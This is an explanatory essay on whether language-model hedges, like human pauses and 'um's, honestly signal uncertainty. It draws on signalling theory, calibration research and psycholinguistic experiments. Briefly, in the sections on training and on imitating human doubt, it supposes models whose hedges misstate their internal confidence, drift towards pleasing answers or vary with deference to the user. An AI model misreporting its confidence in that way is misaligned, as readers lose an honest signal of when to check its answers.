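# Language Model Hedges and Human Hesitations as Honest Signals of Uncertainty

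## What makes a sign of uncertainty honest

People who are unsure of an answer tend to pause, say "um" and use softening phrases such as "I think" or "probably". Listeners take these as signs of doubt and trust the answer less. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use many of the same softening phrases because they learned to write from human text. Readers often have little else to help them decide whether to check a model's answer, so it matters whether the phrases carry the same information when a model writes them.

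Suppose someone asks which sport awards the Stanley Cup. A person pauses, then says "um... hockey, I think". A model writes "I think it is hockey". The person's listener hears the pause, the "um" and the "I think", and the most likely reason for the pause is that the person had not yet come up with the answer. The model's reader has only the words, and the model began with "I think" because, given its training and the question, it assigned that opening a high probability. That probability may be related to how firmly the model would stick to "hockey" if asked again. It may also come from the question's tone or a habit of opening answers that way, and the sentence looks the same in every case.

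### Terms

A disfluency is an interruption in the flow of speech, such as a pause, a repetition or a restart. A filled pause is a pause that the speaker voices as "uh" or "um". A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. Researchers who work on language models often use the term "epistemic markers" instead, though *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) uses it for words that express high certainty as well as low.

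The state behind a person's hedge is a feeling of being more or less sure. For models, researchers use a stand-in called internal confidence, an estimate of how firmly the model holds a claim. They derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, from its hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to each word), or from its answers to the same question asked repeatedly. If a model answers "hockey" to the Stanley Cup question nineteen times out of twenty, its internal confidence in that answer by the last method is 0.95.

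Stated confidence can agree or disagree with the facts, and it can agree or disagree with internal confidence. Agreement with the facts is calibration. Write ŷ for the model's answer, y for the correct one and p̂ for the confidence it attaches to ŷ. The model is calibrated if

P(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂

so that of the answers it gives with confidence 0.45, about 45 in 100 are right. Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and the model's own internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, study it separately from accuracy, and the two do come apart.

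Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It answers "Sydney" every time and writes "The capital is certainly Sydney". The statement is faithful because its wording matches the model's internal confidence. But if the model makes many such errors, its firm statements will be wrong far more often than their wording suggests, and it is badly calibrated. A model can also be calibrated without being faithful. If it gets 70% of a quiz right and attaches "I'm about 70% sure" to every answer, including wild guesses, it is calibrated on that quiz, but its hedges don't help the reader find the guesses.

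People don't usually call someone dishonest for firmly stating a mistaken belief. By that standard, a hedge is honest if it faithfully reflects the speaker's own uncertainty. Readers also want calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, but an honest model can be poorly calibrated out of ignorance.

### Why some signals are hard to fake

In *Animal Signals*, Maynard-Smith and Harper (2003) write that the central problem for biologists who study signals is "Why are animal signals reliable?" They argue that it has several answers, each right in different circumstances. Billings and Blumstein (2019) quote their definition of a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of others, that evolved because it does so, and that works because the receivers' response evolved too. A mosquito can find a mammal by the carbon dioxide in its breath, but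 the gas is only a cue, because the mammal does not breathe out to guide the mosquito. The silence before "hockey" is also basically a cue, while "I think" is a signal, though one shaped largely by cultural history rather than evolution.

An honest signal reliably varies with the state it stands for. Some senders have no reason to signal falsely. In Fraser's example, a lost joey gains nothing by misleading its mother about where it is. But when a sender gains from being believed whether or not the message is true, something has to keep it from signaling falsely.

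A causal link between a signal and what it indicates can keep the signal honest if the sender cannot easily break that link. Biologists call such signals indices. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a nightclub bouncer who flexes his biceps at an unruly customer. The muscle is an index of strength because a weak man lacks the muscle to flex. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on animal communication, includes a kind of index in which the sender's knowledge limits what it can signal. A quick right answer seems to be a signal of this kind, because a person who does not know the answer can give it quickly only by luck. Ignorance delays anyone who is trying to answer correctly, but a delay does not prove ignorance, because anyone can wait or say "um" on purpose. How far listeners can rely on hesitation depends partly on whether speakers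 have more reason to suppress it, which is hard, or to fake it, which is easy.

Another remedy is a cost that falls on false signals. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how able an applicant is. A degree can inform them if study costs able applicants less than it costs the others, because then only the able find it worth having. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued along similar lines about the peacock's tail, and many biologists drew the lesson that a signal has to be expensive to be honest. The lesson does not hold. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest senders need not pay anything. In their simplest example, a sender of quality q who sends the signal s pays

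D(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and ∞ if s > q.

Every sender then signals its true quality, free of charge. More generally, let H(q, r) be what a sender of quality q gains from the response r, and let r(q) be the receiver's best response to quality q. Honesty is stable if, for every false signal q′,

H(q, r(q)) − D(q, q) ≥ H(q, r(q′)) − D(q, q′).

For a signal to be honest, what the sender gains by misleading the receiver must not exceed the extra cost of doing so. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, want to drop the idea of costly signals altogether. They argue that signals are honest because cheating costs more, at the margin, than it brings in.

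If q is how sure a speaker is and s is how sure the speaker sounds, the toy example fits confidence fairly well, but it penalizes only exaggeration. Nobody in it understates, because every sender wants to look good. Real speakers have reasons to understate their confidence. Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that people hedge to be polite and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. Understatement must therefore be penalized too, or speakers will add "I think" to every sentence and it will stop being informative.

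Words take almost no effort to say, so the penalty that keeps them honest usually has to come afterwards, from other people. Lachmann and colleagues explain how such penalties work by comparing sparrows with peacocks. A male sparrow's black bib indicates fighting ability and takes little energy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate that ability. They can easily check a bib's accuracy, at worst by starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot check a peacock's genes before choosing a mate. Lachmann and colleagues predict that arbitrary signals that take little effort to produce will work where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the message. In a game-theory model from *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, such signals can also last between parties with opposed interests who deal with each other repeatedly.

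Among people, the penalty for misleading others is largely damage to one's reputation, which grows when a speaker misleads the same people repeatedly. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, and that a speaker who asserts something commits to its being genuine information. Vervet monkeys show a simpler form of this vigilance, ignoring the alarm calls of an individual that has given a run of false alarms. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned how much vigilance contributes to honesty, and Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that it accounts for a large part of it.

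Hedges are harder to check than plain assertions. If a person says "probably hockey" and turns out to be wrong, that one error doesn't show that they misled anyone. Only a long run of "probably" can show that, and listeners must also agree on what the word means. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and interpreted "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of around 42%.

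### What a model's hedge lacks

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Spots mean measles naturally, so nobody can sensibly add "but he hasn't got measles". Three rings on the bell of a bus mean non-naturally that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats to spare. In Grice's analysis, non-natural meaning depends on someone intending to produce a belief in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, but a deliberate frown conveys displeasure only to an onlooker who takes it as intended to do so.

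In "um... hockey, I think", the silence has something close to what Grice called natural meaning, while "I think" has non-natural meaning. The status of "um" is disputed, since the psychologists Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argue in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* that it is an English word and not just a symptom. The model's "I think" resembles Grice's example of the bell a conductor rings to mean that the bus is full, except that it is doubtful whether the model has anything like a conductor. That doubt alone need not stop a reader from understanding the words, since Grice allowed that a red traffic light means "stop" even though it would be odd to name a person who meant that by a particular change of the light.

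What has dropped out is the silence. A speaker who cannot find a word is late with it, like it or not. A standard language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each token it runs through the same fixed stack of layers. The work grows somewhat with the length of the preceding text, but it does not grow with the difficulty of the question. "Hockey" takes no longer when the model's probabilities divide evenly between hockey and lacrosse than when nearly all of the probability lies on hockey. The division exists inside the model, but the model then selects one token and goes on to the next, and nothing forces a hedge out of it. (Reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, do vary in how much they compute.)

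Training has often discouraged models from hedging. Ulmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, which stand in for human judges during training, gave hedged statements negative scores and scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones. In their own analysis, they found that three of four public datasets for teaching models to follow instructions had more words that strengthen a claim than words that weaken it, though many of the words were ambiguous. Models may also be trained on spoken material with the hesitations edited out. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity* is a proposal to test whether this makes models overconfident, using more than 700 Brazilian television interviews.

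A model's hedge can still be honest. A person's "I think" is also a learned convention with no physical tie to doubt, yet it is useful. Lachmann and colleagues point out that when receivers penalize lying, the pairing of sign and meaning can be arbitrary as long as the receivers understand it. For a model, the penalty can come from training. Developers can penalize hedges that express more or less confidence than the model has internally, and they can do so over many thousands of answers, which is closer scrutiny than any human speaker gets. The resulting hedges might even have something like natural meaning. If "perhaps" appeared only when internal confidence was low, an observer could read it as a doctor reads spots, without first settling whether the model intends anything.

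The weak point is when the penalty applies. A sparrow with a false bib risks a fight whenever it meets another sparrow, whereas a model is typically penalized during training and then used with its weights fixed. Its honesty therefore depends on the habit of hedging honestly carrying over to questions that training did not cover. Later training that rewards pleasing answers could also undo that habit. Számadó and colleagues expect deception in animals where the trade-offs that sustained honesty have gone, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model to stay honest under the same conditions.

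### Imitating human doubt

Ulmer and colleagues propose that models should imitate the way people convey doubt, and call the goal "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They start from a test that the *Columbia Journalism Review* ran in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Of 40 relevant papers since 2022, 61% had models express confidence as numbers, and only 16% looked at hedges that form a natural part of the answer. Ulmer and colleagues want models to use phrases similar to those people use at similar probabilities, adapt to the particular user, and choose between words and numbers to suit the occasion. They assume that people will treat chatbots somewhat like people anyway, and they want to limit the harm from this, not make models seem more human.

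Not all of this proposal serves honesty, because human hedging conveys more than doubt. People hedge more when they address a superior, and hearers take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the illness is deafness than when it is insomnia. Models already show some of this sensitivity to setting. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while assigning them different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. As a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. Calibration varied widely between roles, although the questions stayed the same. A model that imitated people perfectly would also hedge out of deference. The demand for consistency is the part of the proposal that bears on honesty, and it conflicts with personalisation whenever adapting to a user means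 changing which phrase goes with which probability.

### Four tests

A hedge or a hesitation that is to serve as an honest signal of uncertainty should pass four tests.

1. The sign varies with the internal state. Hedges should be more common where the speaker or model is less sure. A model that writes "I think" as often before its certainties as before its guesses fails, however modest it sounds.
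2. It varies by degrees. "Almost certainly", "probably" and "possibly" should go with successively lower confidence, so that a reader learns more than whether some doubt exists.
3. It keeps its meaning on new tasks and under pressure. "Probably" should stand for about the same confidence in medicine as in sports trivia, including when the person asking would plainly prefer a firm answer.
4. Receivers read it correctly. Liu and Cohan point out that a model might use "perhaps" when its confidence is high, against human habit, and still use it consistently. A reader who did not know the code would then doubt the answers that the model held most firmly.

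## Do human hesitations track difficulty in finding an answer?

Human hesitation can serve as a standard for models only if it varies with how sure the speaker is. The clearest evidence that it varies this way comes from a quiz.

### Answering questions aloud

The Stanley Cup question comes from an experiment by the psychologists Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark, reported in *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993). Twenty-five students each answered 40 factual questions in a one-on-one conversation. The questions ranged from easy to hard, but every correct answer was a single word, so the students didn't have to plan a sentence and spent most of any delay looking for the word. Later they rated how likely they thought they were to recognise each answer, known as their feeling of knowing, and then took a recognition test.

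The weaker a student's feeling of knowing, the longer the answer took and the more often "uh" or "um" came before it. Students with weaker feelings also gave more answers with a rising tone, as if asking a question, and added more hedges such as "I guess", though nothing physical forced them to hedge. The hedges matter most for the comparison with models, because a model's text has no pauses or tone of voice. Students also did worse on the recognition test where the feeling was weak, so the feeling was related to what they actually knew.

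A delay signaled doubt only when an answer followed it. When students gave up on a question, they said "I don't know" faster if they had a weaker feeling that they knew the answer. Someone who has never followed ice hockey can give up at once on a question about the Stanley Cup, while someone with the answer on the tip of their tongue keeps searching.

Clark and Fox Tree report that students began their final answer an average of 8.83 seconds after the end of the question when they said "um", 2.65 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.23 seconds when they said neither. The pause after the filler averaged 4.12 seconds for "um" and 1.00 second for "uh". Students choose between "um" and "uh" before they produce the answer, so the choice must reflect some estimate of how long the search will take.

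"Uh" is much less informative than "um" here. It added only 0.42 seconds to the wait, and Clark and Fox Tree cite measurements in which the sound itself lasts 0.33 to 0.48 seconds on average. So the students who said "uh" seem to have found their answers about as fast as those who said nothing.

One weakness of the experiment is that the students rated their feeling of knowing after they had answered, so some may have rated a question lower because they remembered struggling with it. But the link between "um" and long waits does not depend on the ratings. Swerts and Krahmer (2005) also found more disfluencies when speakers were less certain.

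Hesitation is also associated with difficulty answering questions outside quizzes. In *Disfluent Responses to Job Interview Questions and What They Entail*, Brosy, Bangerter and Mayor (2016) studied 62 candidates for a research assistant's job. An interviewer asked each candidate for four examples of times they had shown a skill such as persuasion or stress management. The natural response is a story, but candidates need time to think of a suitable event and may not find one. Longer delays predicted inappropriate first responses, such as a general opinion or self-description instead of a story. Brosy and colleagues also cite work on survey interviews in which disfluent respondents more often needed the question clarified and were more likely to answer inaccurately.

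Candidates who delayed answering also got weaker recommendations from professional recruiters. Speakers in that position have a reason to hide their hesitations, but the obvious way is to start talking before they have found a good answer.

### Hesitations before single words

People have to find words whenever they talk, not only when they answer quiz questions. Maclay and Osgood (1959), in *Hesitation Phenomena in Spontaneous English Speech*, found that speakers hesitate more before content words, such as nouns and verbs, than before words such as "the" and "of", which are few and easy to predict. Beattie and Butterworth (1979), in *Contextual Probability and Word Frequency as Determinants of Pauses and Errors in Spontaneous Speech*, linked hesitations to words that are rare or unlikely in context.

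Schachter and colleagues (1991), in *Speech Disfluency and the Structure of Knowledge*, proposed that people say "uh" and "um" more when they have more ways to continue. They counted these sounds in university lectures and found more in the humanities than in the natural sciences, where there are fewer ways to make a given point. The difference disappeared when they interviewed lecturers from the different fields about a common topic, so it is unlikely that hesitant people had just chosen the humanities.

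Large language models have made it possible to test the link between hesitation and unpredictability on a much larger scale. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used one to estimate how predictable each word was in a sample from 1,469 English conversations held over Zoom. They measured the surprise of a word w in a context C, here the preceding 128 tokens, as

surprise(w) = −log₂ P(w | C)

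Bits measure how surprising a word is. A word with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each additional bit halves the probability. In stretches of uninterrupted speech, the average was about four bits per word, which corresponds to a probability of one in sixteen.

A disfluency just before a word ("uh", "um" or "like") predicted 1.71 extra bits of surprise, meaning the word was about 3.3 times less probable. Silence was a weaker sign, since an additional pause of 150 milliseconds predicted only 0.16 extra bits. If that relationship stayed linear, it would take about 1.6 seconds of silence to match one "um".

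An obvious worry is that the "um" itself confuses the language model and makes the next word look less predictable than it is. Bergey and DeDeo checked this by deleting disfluencies from 558 passages and measuring again. The next word became harder for the model to predict, by 1.7 bits on average, so if anything the original figure is too low. (The model apparently makes some use of "um" as a clue to what comes next.)

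Still, disfluencies, pauses and lengthening of the preceding word together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in surprise. Timing errors in the transcripts explain part of this, but people also hesitate for reasons other than trouble finding a word. Bergey and DeDeo give the example of a teacher telling a student that they got an F on an exam they badly failed. The teacher may well pause before the F to be sure that it is right, even though it is entirely predictable.

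Speakers in the recordings that Clark and Fox Tree studied also hesitated for other reasons. When a host offers vermouth, whisky or wine, the guest answers "uh, oh dear". The guest knows what all three are but can't decide. Planning a sentence also takes time. An intonation unit is a stretch of speech with a single melody, often a clause. The speakers produced 43 fillers per 1,000 opportunities at the boundary of a unit, 27 after its first word, and 13 later on, when much of the planning was over. An "um" before a one-word answer to a factual question is therefore much better evidence of doubt about the fact than an "um" in the middle of an explanation.

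### What the feeling of knowing is based on

Asher Koriat (1993) argued in *How Do We Know That We Know?* that people's feeling of knowing comes from trying to remember an answer and judging by how much comes to mind and how easily. He rejected the view, put forward by the psychologist Joseph Hart in the 1960s, that people who can't produce an answer can still detect directly whether it is stored in memory.

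Koriat had people study short nonsense strings of letters, recall as many letters as they could and then rate how likely they were to recognise the whole string. The more letters they recalled, the higher they rated their chances, whether or not the letters were right. The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, because most of the letters that came to mind were right. So the feeling of knowing is an inference from indirect evidence, and its accuracy depends on how reliable that evidence is.

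On this account, a person who hears "Stanley Cup" and immediately thinks of ice, skates and a large silver trophy will feel sure they know the sport before they name it. The same process creates false confidence when misleading information comes to mind easily. Someone who immediately thinks of Sydney's harbour and opera house may say that Sydney is Australia's capital without an "um".

Human hesitation therefore reflects the speaker's estimate of what they remember, and only indirectly what they actually remember. Like a model's hedge, it can reflect that estimate faithfully even when the estimate is poorly calibrated, so the two are more alike than they may first seem.

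### Is "um" a symptom or a word?

How far listeners can trust "um" depends partly on whether speakers choose to say it.

Clark and Fox Tree think that human hesitations do track difficulty in finding an answer. They count "um" as a word, and think speakers who notice a delay coming announce it with "uh" if they expect it to be minor and "um" if they expect it to be major. Their main evidence is a set of 50 British conversations, totaling 170,000 words, which linguists recorded between 1961 and 1976, mostly without the speakers' knowledge. Speakers delayed further after 61% of their "um"s and 29% of their "uh"s. The pauses were also longer after "um", averaging 0.68 units compared with 0.25 after "uh", where the unit is based on the speaker's own rhythm.

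Clark and Fox Tree present evidence that speakers control fillers such as "uh" and "um". University lecturers averaged 3.23 fillers a minute when lecturing and 5.18 in interviews, even though they paused more when lecturing. In another study, people who spoke in time to a metronome produced 2.06 fillers a minute, compared with 8.98 when speaking freely, at the same overall rate of speech. Clark and Fox Tree add that recordings of US presidents' inaugural addresses from 1940 to 1996 contain no "uh" or "um", but this is weaker evidence because presidents normally read those speeches from a prepared text.

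Pronunciation also gives a reason to doubt that "uh" is merely a symptom of trouble. Speakers often attach "uh" to the word before it, so that "the" plus "uh" comes out as "thee-yuh". Someone who ran into trouble only after saying "thuh" would say "thuh uh". To say "thee-yuh", the speaker must have planned the "uh" before starting "the".

O'Connell and Kowal (2005), in *Uh and Um Revisited*, challenged the timing evidence. They measured pauses acoustically in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton, whereas the British data came from trained listeners' judgments. Most of the "uh"s and "um"s in the interviews had no silence after them. When there was a silence, its length after "uh" overlapped so much with its length after "um" that, O'Connell and Kowal argued, no listener could have relied on the difference.

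In Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* (2014), the linguist Mark Liberman repeated the comparison on Switchboard, a far larger set of American telephone calls containing 21,076 "um"s and 68,991 "uh"s. As in the British recordings, silence came after "um" more often than after "uh", but the silences were almost the same length after both.

| Type of speech | Further delay after "um" | Further delay after "uh" | Source |
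|---|---|---|---|
| British conversations | 61% | 29% | Clark and Fox Tree |
| British answering-machine messages | 69% | 33% | Clark and Fox Tree |
| Americans retelling a short film | 90% | 76% | Clark and Fox Tree |
| American telephone calls | 74% | 49% | Language Log |

Clark and Fox Tree, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, replied that their critics had confused delays with silences. Saying "um" is itself a delay, and a longer one than saying "uh" (the medians in Switchboard are 417 and 286 milliseconds). Speakers also can't know how long they will be stuck, so they use "uh" and "um" to announce the delay they expect, and they are sometimes wrong. When Clark and Fox Tree reanalysed the Clinton data, they found an average silence of 340 milliseconds after "uh" and 420 after "um", a statistically reliable difference.

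They also object that the critics treated all pauses alike. A one-second silence is disruptive within a clause but unremarkable between clauses. In the British recordings, "um" came before about 4% of the shortest silences within clauses and 21% of the longest. For "uh", the rate rose from about 4% to 10%. Between clauses, the rates changed little with the length of the silence.

This reply supports part of the original claim, since a further delay is more likely after "um" in every set of recordings in the table. But a difference of 80 milliseconds, with heavy overlap, is of little use to a listener who hears one "um", and the idea that "um" signals a long silence to come fits the quiz much better than the telephone calls. The British figures also show that even before the longest silences within clauses, speakers used neither sound about 69% of the time.

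Another objection is that disfluencies may not be meant for listeners. In *Disfluency in Dialogue*, Finlayson and Corley (2012) compared people talking to a partner with people talking alone. If speakers produced disfluencies as messages to a listener, they should have produced more of them with a partner. They were no more disfluent in dialogue, and the mix of types did not change. Clark and Fox Tree did not address this result in their reply. They focused on an earlier paper by Corley and Stewart and argued that studies of listeners' reactions cannot settle whether speakers choose their "um"s.

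Finlayson and Corley's result makes it unlikely that people say "um" mainly for the listener's benefit. It is weaker evidence about whether "um" is a word, since people also use words when they talk to themselves. Kirjavainen et al. (2021) later found more support for treating filled pauses as linguistic items, and suggested that some could even count as grammatical items such as suffixes.

Speakers can suppress "um" more easily than they can suppress the delay, which matters for how honest each signal is. The lecturers, for example, used over a third fewer fillers in front of an audience than in the interview, yet they paused more. A listener who counted only the "um"s would have thought they were more at ease in the lecture hall.

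### Thinking aloud over four options

In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) asked 50 Turkish speakers 40 general knowledge questions each, such as how many eyes a bee has. Participants first saw each question alone and rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 4. They then saw four possible answers, thought aloud for as long as they liked, chose one answer and rated their confidence in it, again from 1 to 4. The researchers analysed 1,986 trials, after dropping 14 in which the participant said nothing.

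Participants were less confident on trials where they were more disfluent, but the effect was very small. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rate of disfluency was associated with a drop of 0.08 points on the four-point confidence scale (b = −0.08, p < .001). Disfluency did not predict participants' earlier feeling of knowing or whether their answer was right.

The timing of the ratings may explain why this result differs from that of Smith and Clark, who found that hesitation followed the feeling of knowing. Their students gave that rating after answering, when they could remember how the search had gone. Yılmaz's participants gave it before they had seen the options or begun to think aloud. Disfluency did predict the rating they gave after speaking, which is closer in timing to Smith and Clark's.

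The tasks also differ in what the speaker has to do. A student looking for "hockey" has to find one word, and nearly everything before it is part of the search. A participant choosing among four options has already been shown the answer and has to recognise it or reason towards it. Participants used about 37 words per question to do this. Someone can be certain of an answer and still stumble while explaining why, or have no idea and guess aloud fluently.

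Yılmaz and colleagues measured disfluencies per 100 words over the whole trial, so a pause before the final choice counted the same as a pause in the middle of a remark. They also counted any silence over 200 milliseconds, and of roughly 17 disfluencies per 100 words, about 14 were silent pauses and only two or three were sounds like "uh" and "um". Their result is therefore weak evidence about the specific sign that worked best in the quiz, a long wait with an "um" before a single word.

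Two other features of the design made a link with knowledge harder to find. The researchers removed questions that more than 85% of a pilot group got right, to avoid one-word replies, but this also removed many cases in which people would have known the answer and said it fluently. The feeling of knowing was also a poor measure of knowledge in this study, because participants with higher ratings did not get significantly more answers right (r = 0.10).

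The lack of a clear link between disfluency and accuracy is harder to explain away. More disfluent answers were slightly less likely to be right, as expected, but chance could easily have produced this pattern (p = .26). Although a small effect is still possible, the data count against any claim that a listener can pick out wrong answers by counting the pauses in a long explanation.

Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that disfluency may itself lower confidence, because people notice themselves stumbling and conclude that they are unsure. This fits Koriat's view that feelings of confidence are inferences. They describe an experiment by Koriat and Nussinson in which people who contracted their eyebrows while studying judged that they had learned the material less well than people who raised theirs, apparently because they took their own frown as a sign of difficulty. The new study can't show whether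 disfluency lowers confidence or low confidence causes disfluency, since the researchers didn't manipulate how fluently participants spoke. If disfluency does lower confidence, human hesitation matches doubt partly because people adjust their doubt to fit their hesitation.

Gestures make hesitations even harder to interpret. Participants who moved their hands more in a trial were more confident afterwards, though no more accurate. Gesturing also weakened the link between disfluency and low confidence, which by the study's estimates was about half as strong when someone gestured one standard deviation more than average.

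### How strong the human standard is

Hesitation is a good sign of doubt when a person has to recall a short fact, but a poor one in extended speech. In the quiz, the differences in hesitation were large enough for an attentive listener to use. In the thinking-aloud study, they appeared only as an average over nearly 2,000 trials, and they did not predict accuracy. Most requests to chatbots call for something closer to an explanation than a one-word answer, and that is where the human evidence is weakest.

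To interpret an "um", a listener also has to know how often that speaker normally says it. The 65 speakers in the British recordings used from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per 1,000 words, with a median of 17.3. In the study by Yılmaz and colleagues, disfluency and confidence were linked from trial to trial, but people who were more disfluent overall were not less confident overall (r = −0.015).

A model's hedges should likewise be judged against how often that model usually hedges. People's hesitations don't meet a stricter standard, and they don't meet even this one in every task. Frequent hedging alone doesn't mean a model fails the standard, because it may still hedge more when uncertain, just as a person who says "um" in every sentence may say it more when stuck.

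Nearly all of the human evidence concerns pauses, "uh" and "um", which ordinary written answers lack. Models do produce hedges such as "I guess", but the evidence in this literature that human hedges track difficulty in finding an answer comes mainly from Smith and Clark's study of 25 students.

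## How listeners read hesitations

Listeners learn from a hesitation only if they notice it and read it correctly. The psychologists Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams tested this by playing people recorded quiz responses and asking them to judge how much each speaker knew.

### Rating another person's knowledge

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's quiz and got similar results. In a second experiment, listeners heard recordings of the responses and rated how likely each speaker was to know the answer. This rating is the listener's feeling of another's knowing. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came after a longer delay or had a rising tone. When the speaker said "I don't know", a longer delay raised the rating instead.

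The reversal makes sense if listeners take a delay to mean that the speaker is searching. Speakers in Smith and Clark's quiz searched longer before giving up when they felt closer to knowing the answer, so listeners were right to treat a slow "I don't know" as a better sign of knowledge than a quick one.

In spontaneous recordings, a slow answer often has a rising tone and an "um" as well, so it's unclear which feature listeners relied on. Brennan and Williams therefore edited the recordings so that responses came after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers lower after the longer pause and non-answers higher. The effect was stronger when the pause contained an "uh" or "um" than when it was silent. But Brennan and Williams found no difference in meaning between "uh" and "um", although "um" had gone with far longer waits in Smith and Clark's quiz.

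Listeners may not judge speakers this way in everyday life. *It's not just What you say; it's How you say it*, an Edinburgh thesis, objects that a rating scale forces people to reflect on a speaker when they otherwise might not. In three experiments in *Don't hesitate! The length of inter-turn gaps influences observers' interactional attributions*, a longer gap between a question and its reply changed what observers concluded about the exchange. The effect depended partly on whether they expected the question to take some thought. None of the effects appeared in a fourth experiment, which presented the questions and replies within their original conversations. People following a whole conversation have other evidence about the speakers, so they may rely less on a pause.

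### Speakers who are seen as well as heard

Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, filmed 20 Dutch adults answering 40 quiz questions. Annotators marked delays, fillers, high final pitch, smiles, eyebrow movements, glances away and "funny faces", such as a grimace. The more of these vocal and facial features an answer had, the weaker the speaker's feeling of knowing (r = −0.42). For non-answers the relationship reversed, and more features went with a stronger feeling of knowing (r = 0.46).

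They then showed a selection of the clips to observers with picture only, sound only or both. Observers could tell strong from weak feelings of knowing in all three conditions. They did best with picture and sound together, and found answers easier to judge than non-answers.

Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, repeated the quiz with 21 children aged seven and eight, using easier questions. They then had 40 adults and 40 seven- and eight-year-olds judge clips of either adult or child speakers. The ratings below run from 0 (very uncertain) to 1 (very certain).

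| Speakers | Judges | Rating when speaker felt sure | Rating when speaker felt unsure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Children | Adults | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Adults | Children | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Children | Children | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The gaps are probably larger than for ordinary answers, because Krahmer and Swerts picked clips from the top and bottom of each speaker's range. Even so, adults were clearly easier to read than children, and better at reading others.

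The children had a sense of what they knew. On a scale from 0 to 1, their feeling of knowing averaged 0.96 for correct answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, a wider gap than the adults' 0.94 and 0.70. Their delays reflected this feeling about as clearly as the adults' delays did. But the feeling averaged 0.85 for answers with an "uh" and 0.91 for answers without one, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier report on the same experiments, *Signaling and detecting uncertainty in audiovisual speech by children and adults*, Krahmer and Swerts (2004) suggest that the explanation has to do with self-presentation. If they are right, adults have partly learned to show their doubt for the benefit of an audience, while searching for an answer causes a delay at any age.

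### Sounding unsure and not knowing

All of these experiments either compared listeners' ratings with how sure the speaker felt or asked which features changed the ratings. Feeling sure is different from knowing, although the two are related in a quiz. The adults filmed by Swerts and colleagues had an average feeling of knowing of 6.55 on a seven-point scale when their answers were correct and 5.29 when they were wrong. But if a speaker is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a listener who correctly reads that confidence will believe the mistake.

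Listeners can also think a speaker is ignorant when the speaker is not. Avcı, Özer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, ran two studies of how people judge speakers who give directions. In the first study, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, 42 young Turkish speakers watched clips of people speaking spontaneously and rated the fluent ones as more knowledgeable than the disfluent ones. Whether the people in the clips gestured made no significant difference to the ratings.

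In the second study, 43 new participants watched an actress deliver scripted directions, either fluently or with pauses and errors at set points. She kept her hands still, drew shapes in the air or moved her hands to the rhythm of her speech. Participants again gave lower ratings to the disfluent versions, whatever she did with her hands. The actress followed a script in both the fluent and disfluent versions, so the lower ratings can't reflect any difference in what she knew.

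The finding that gestures had no effect is less certain. The clips lasted only two or three sentences, and in the second study the gestures often coincided with the stumbles. But listeners may lose little by ignoring gestures. In the experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, people who gestured more felt more confident but were no more accurate.

Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, compared people's judgments with what the speaker turned out to know. After attempting general knowledge questions, 106 people predicted which of the answers they had missed they would recognise in a multiple-choice test. For each person, an observer who had watched the attempts and a judge who knew almost nothing about the person also predicted which answers that person would recognise. The people themselves predicted most accurately, followed by the observers and then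 the judges.

Watching someone try to remember therefore helps, but less than being that person. It is harder to say how much hesitation contributes. The observers' predictions were related to whether the person gave a wrong answer or none, how long they took to give up, and how plausible their wrong answers were. Only the time taken to give up is a hesitation, and judging plausibility requires some knowledge of the subject. The experiment also covered only questions that people had failed to answer, so it didn't test how well observers can tell right answers from wrong ones.

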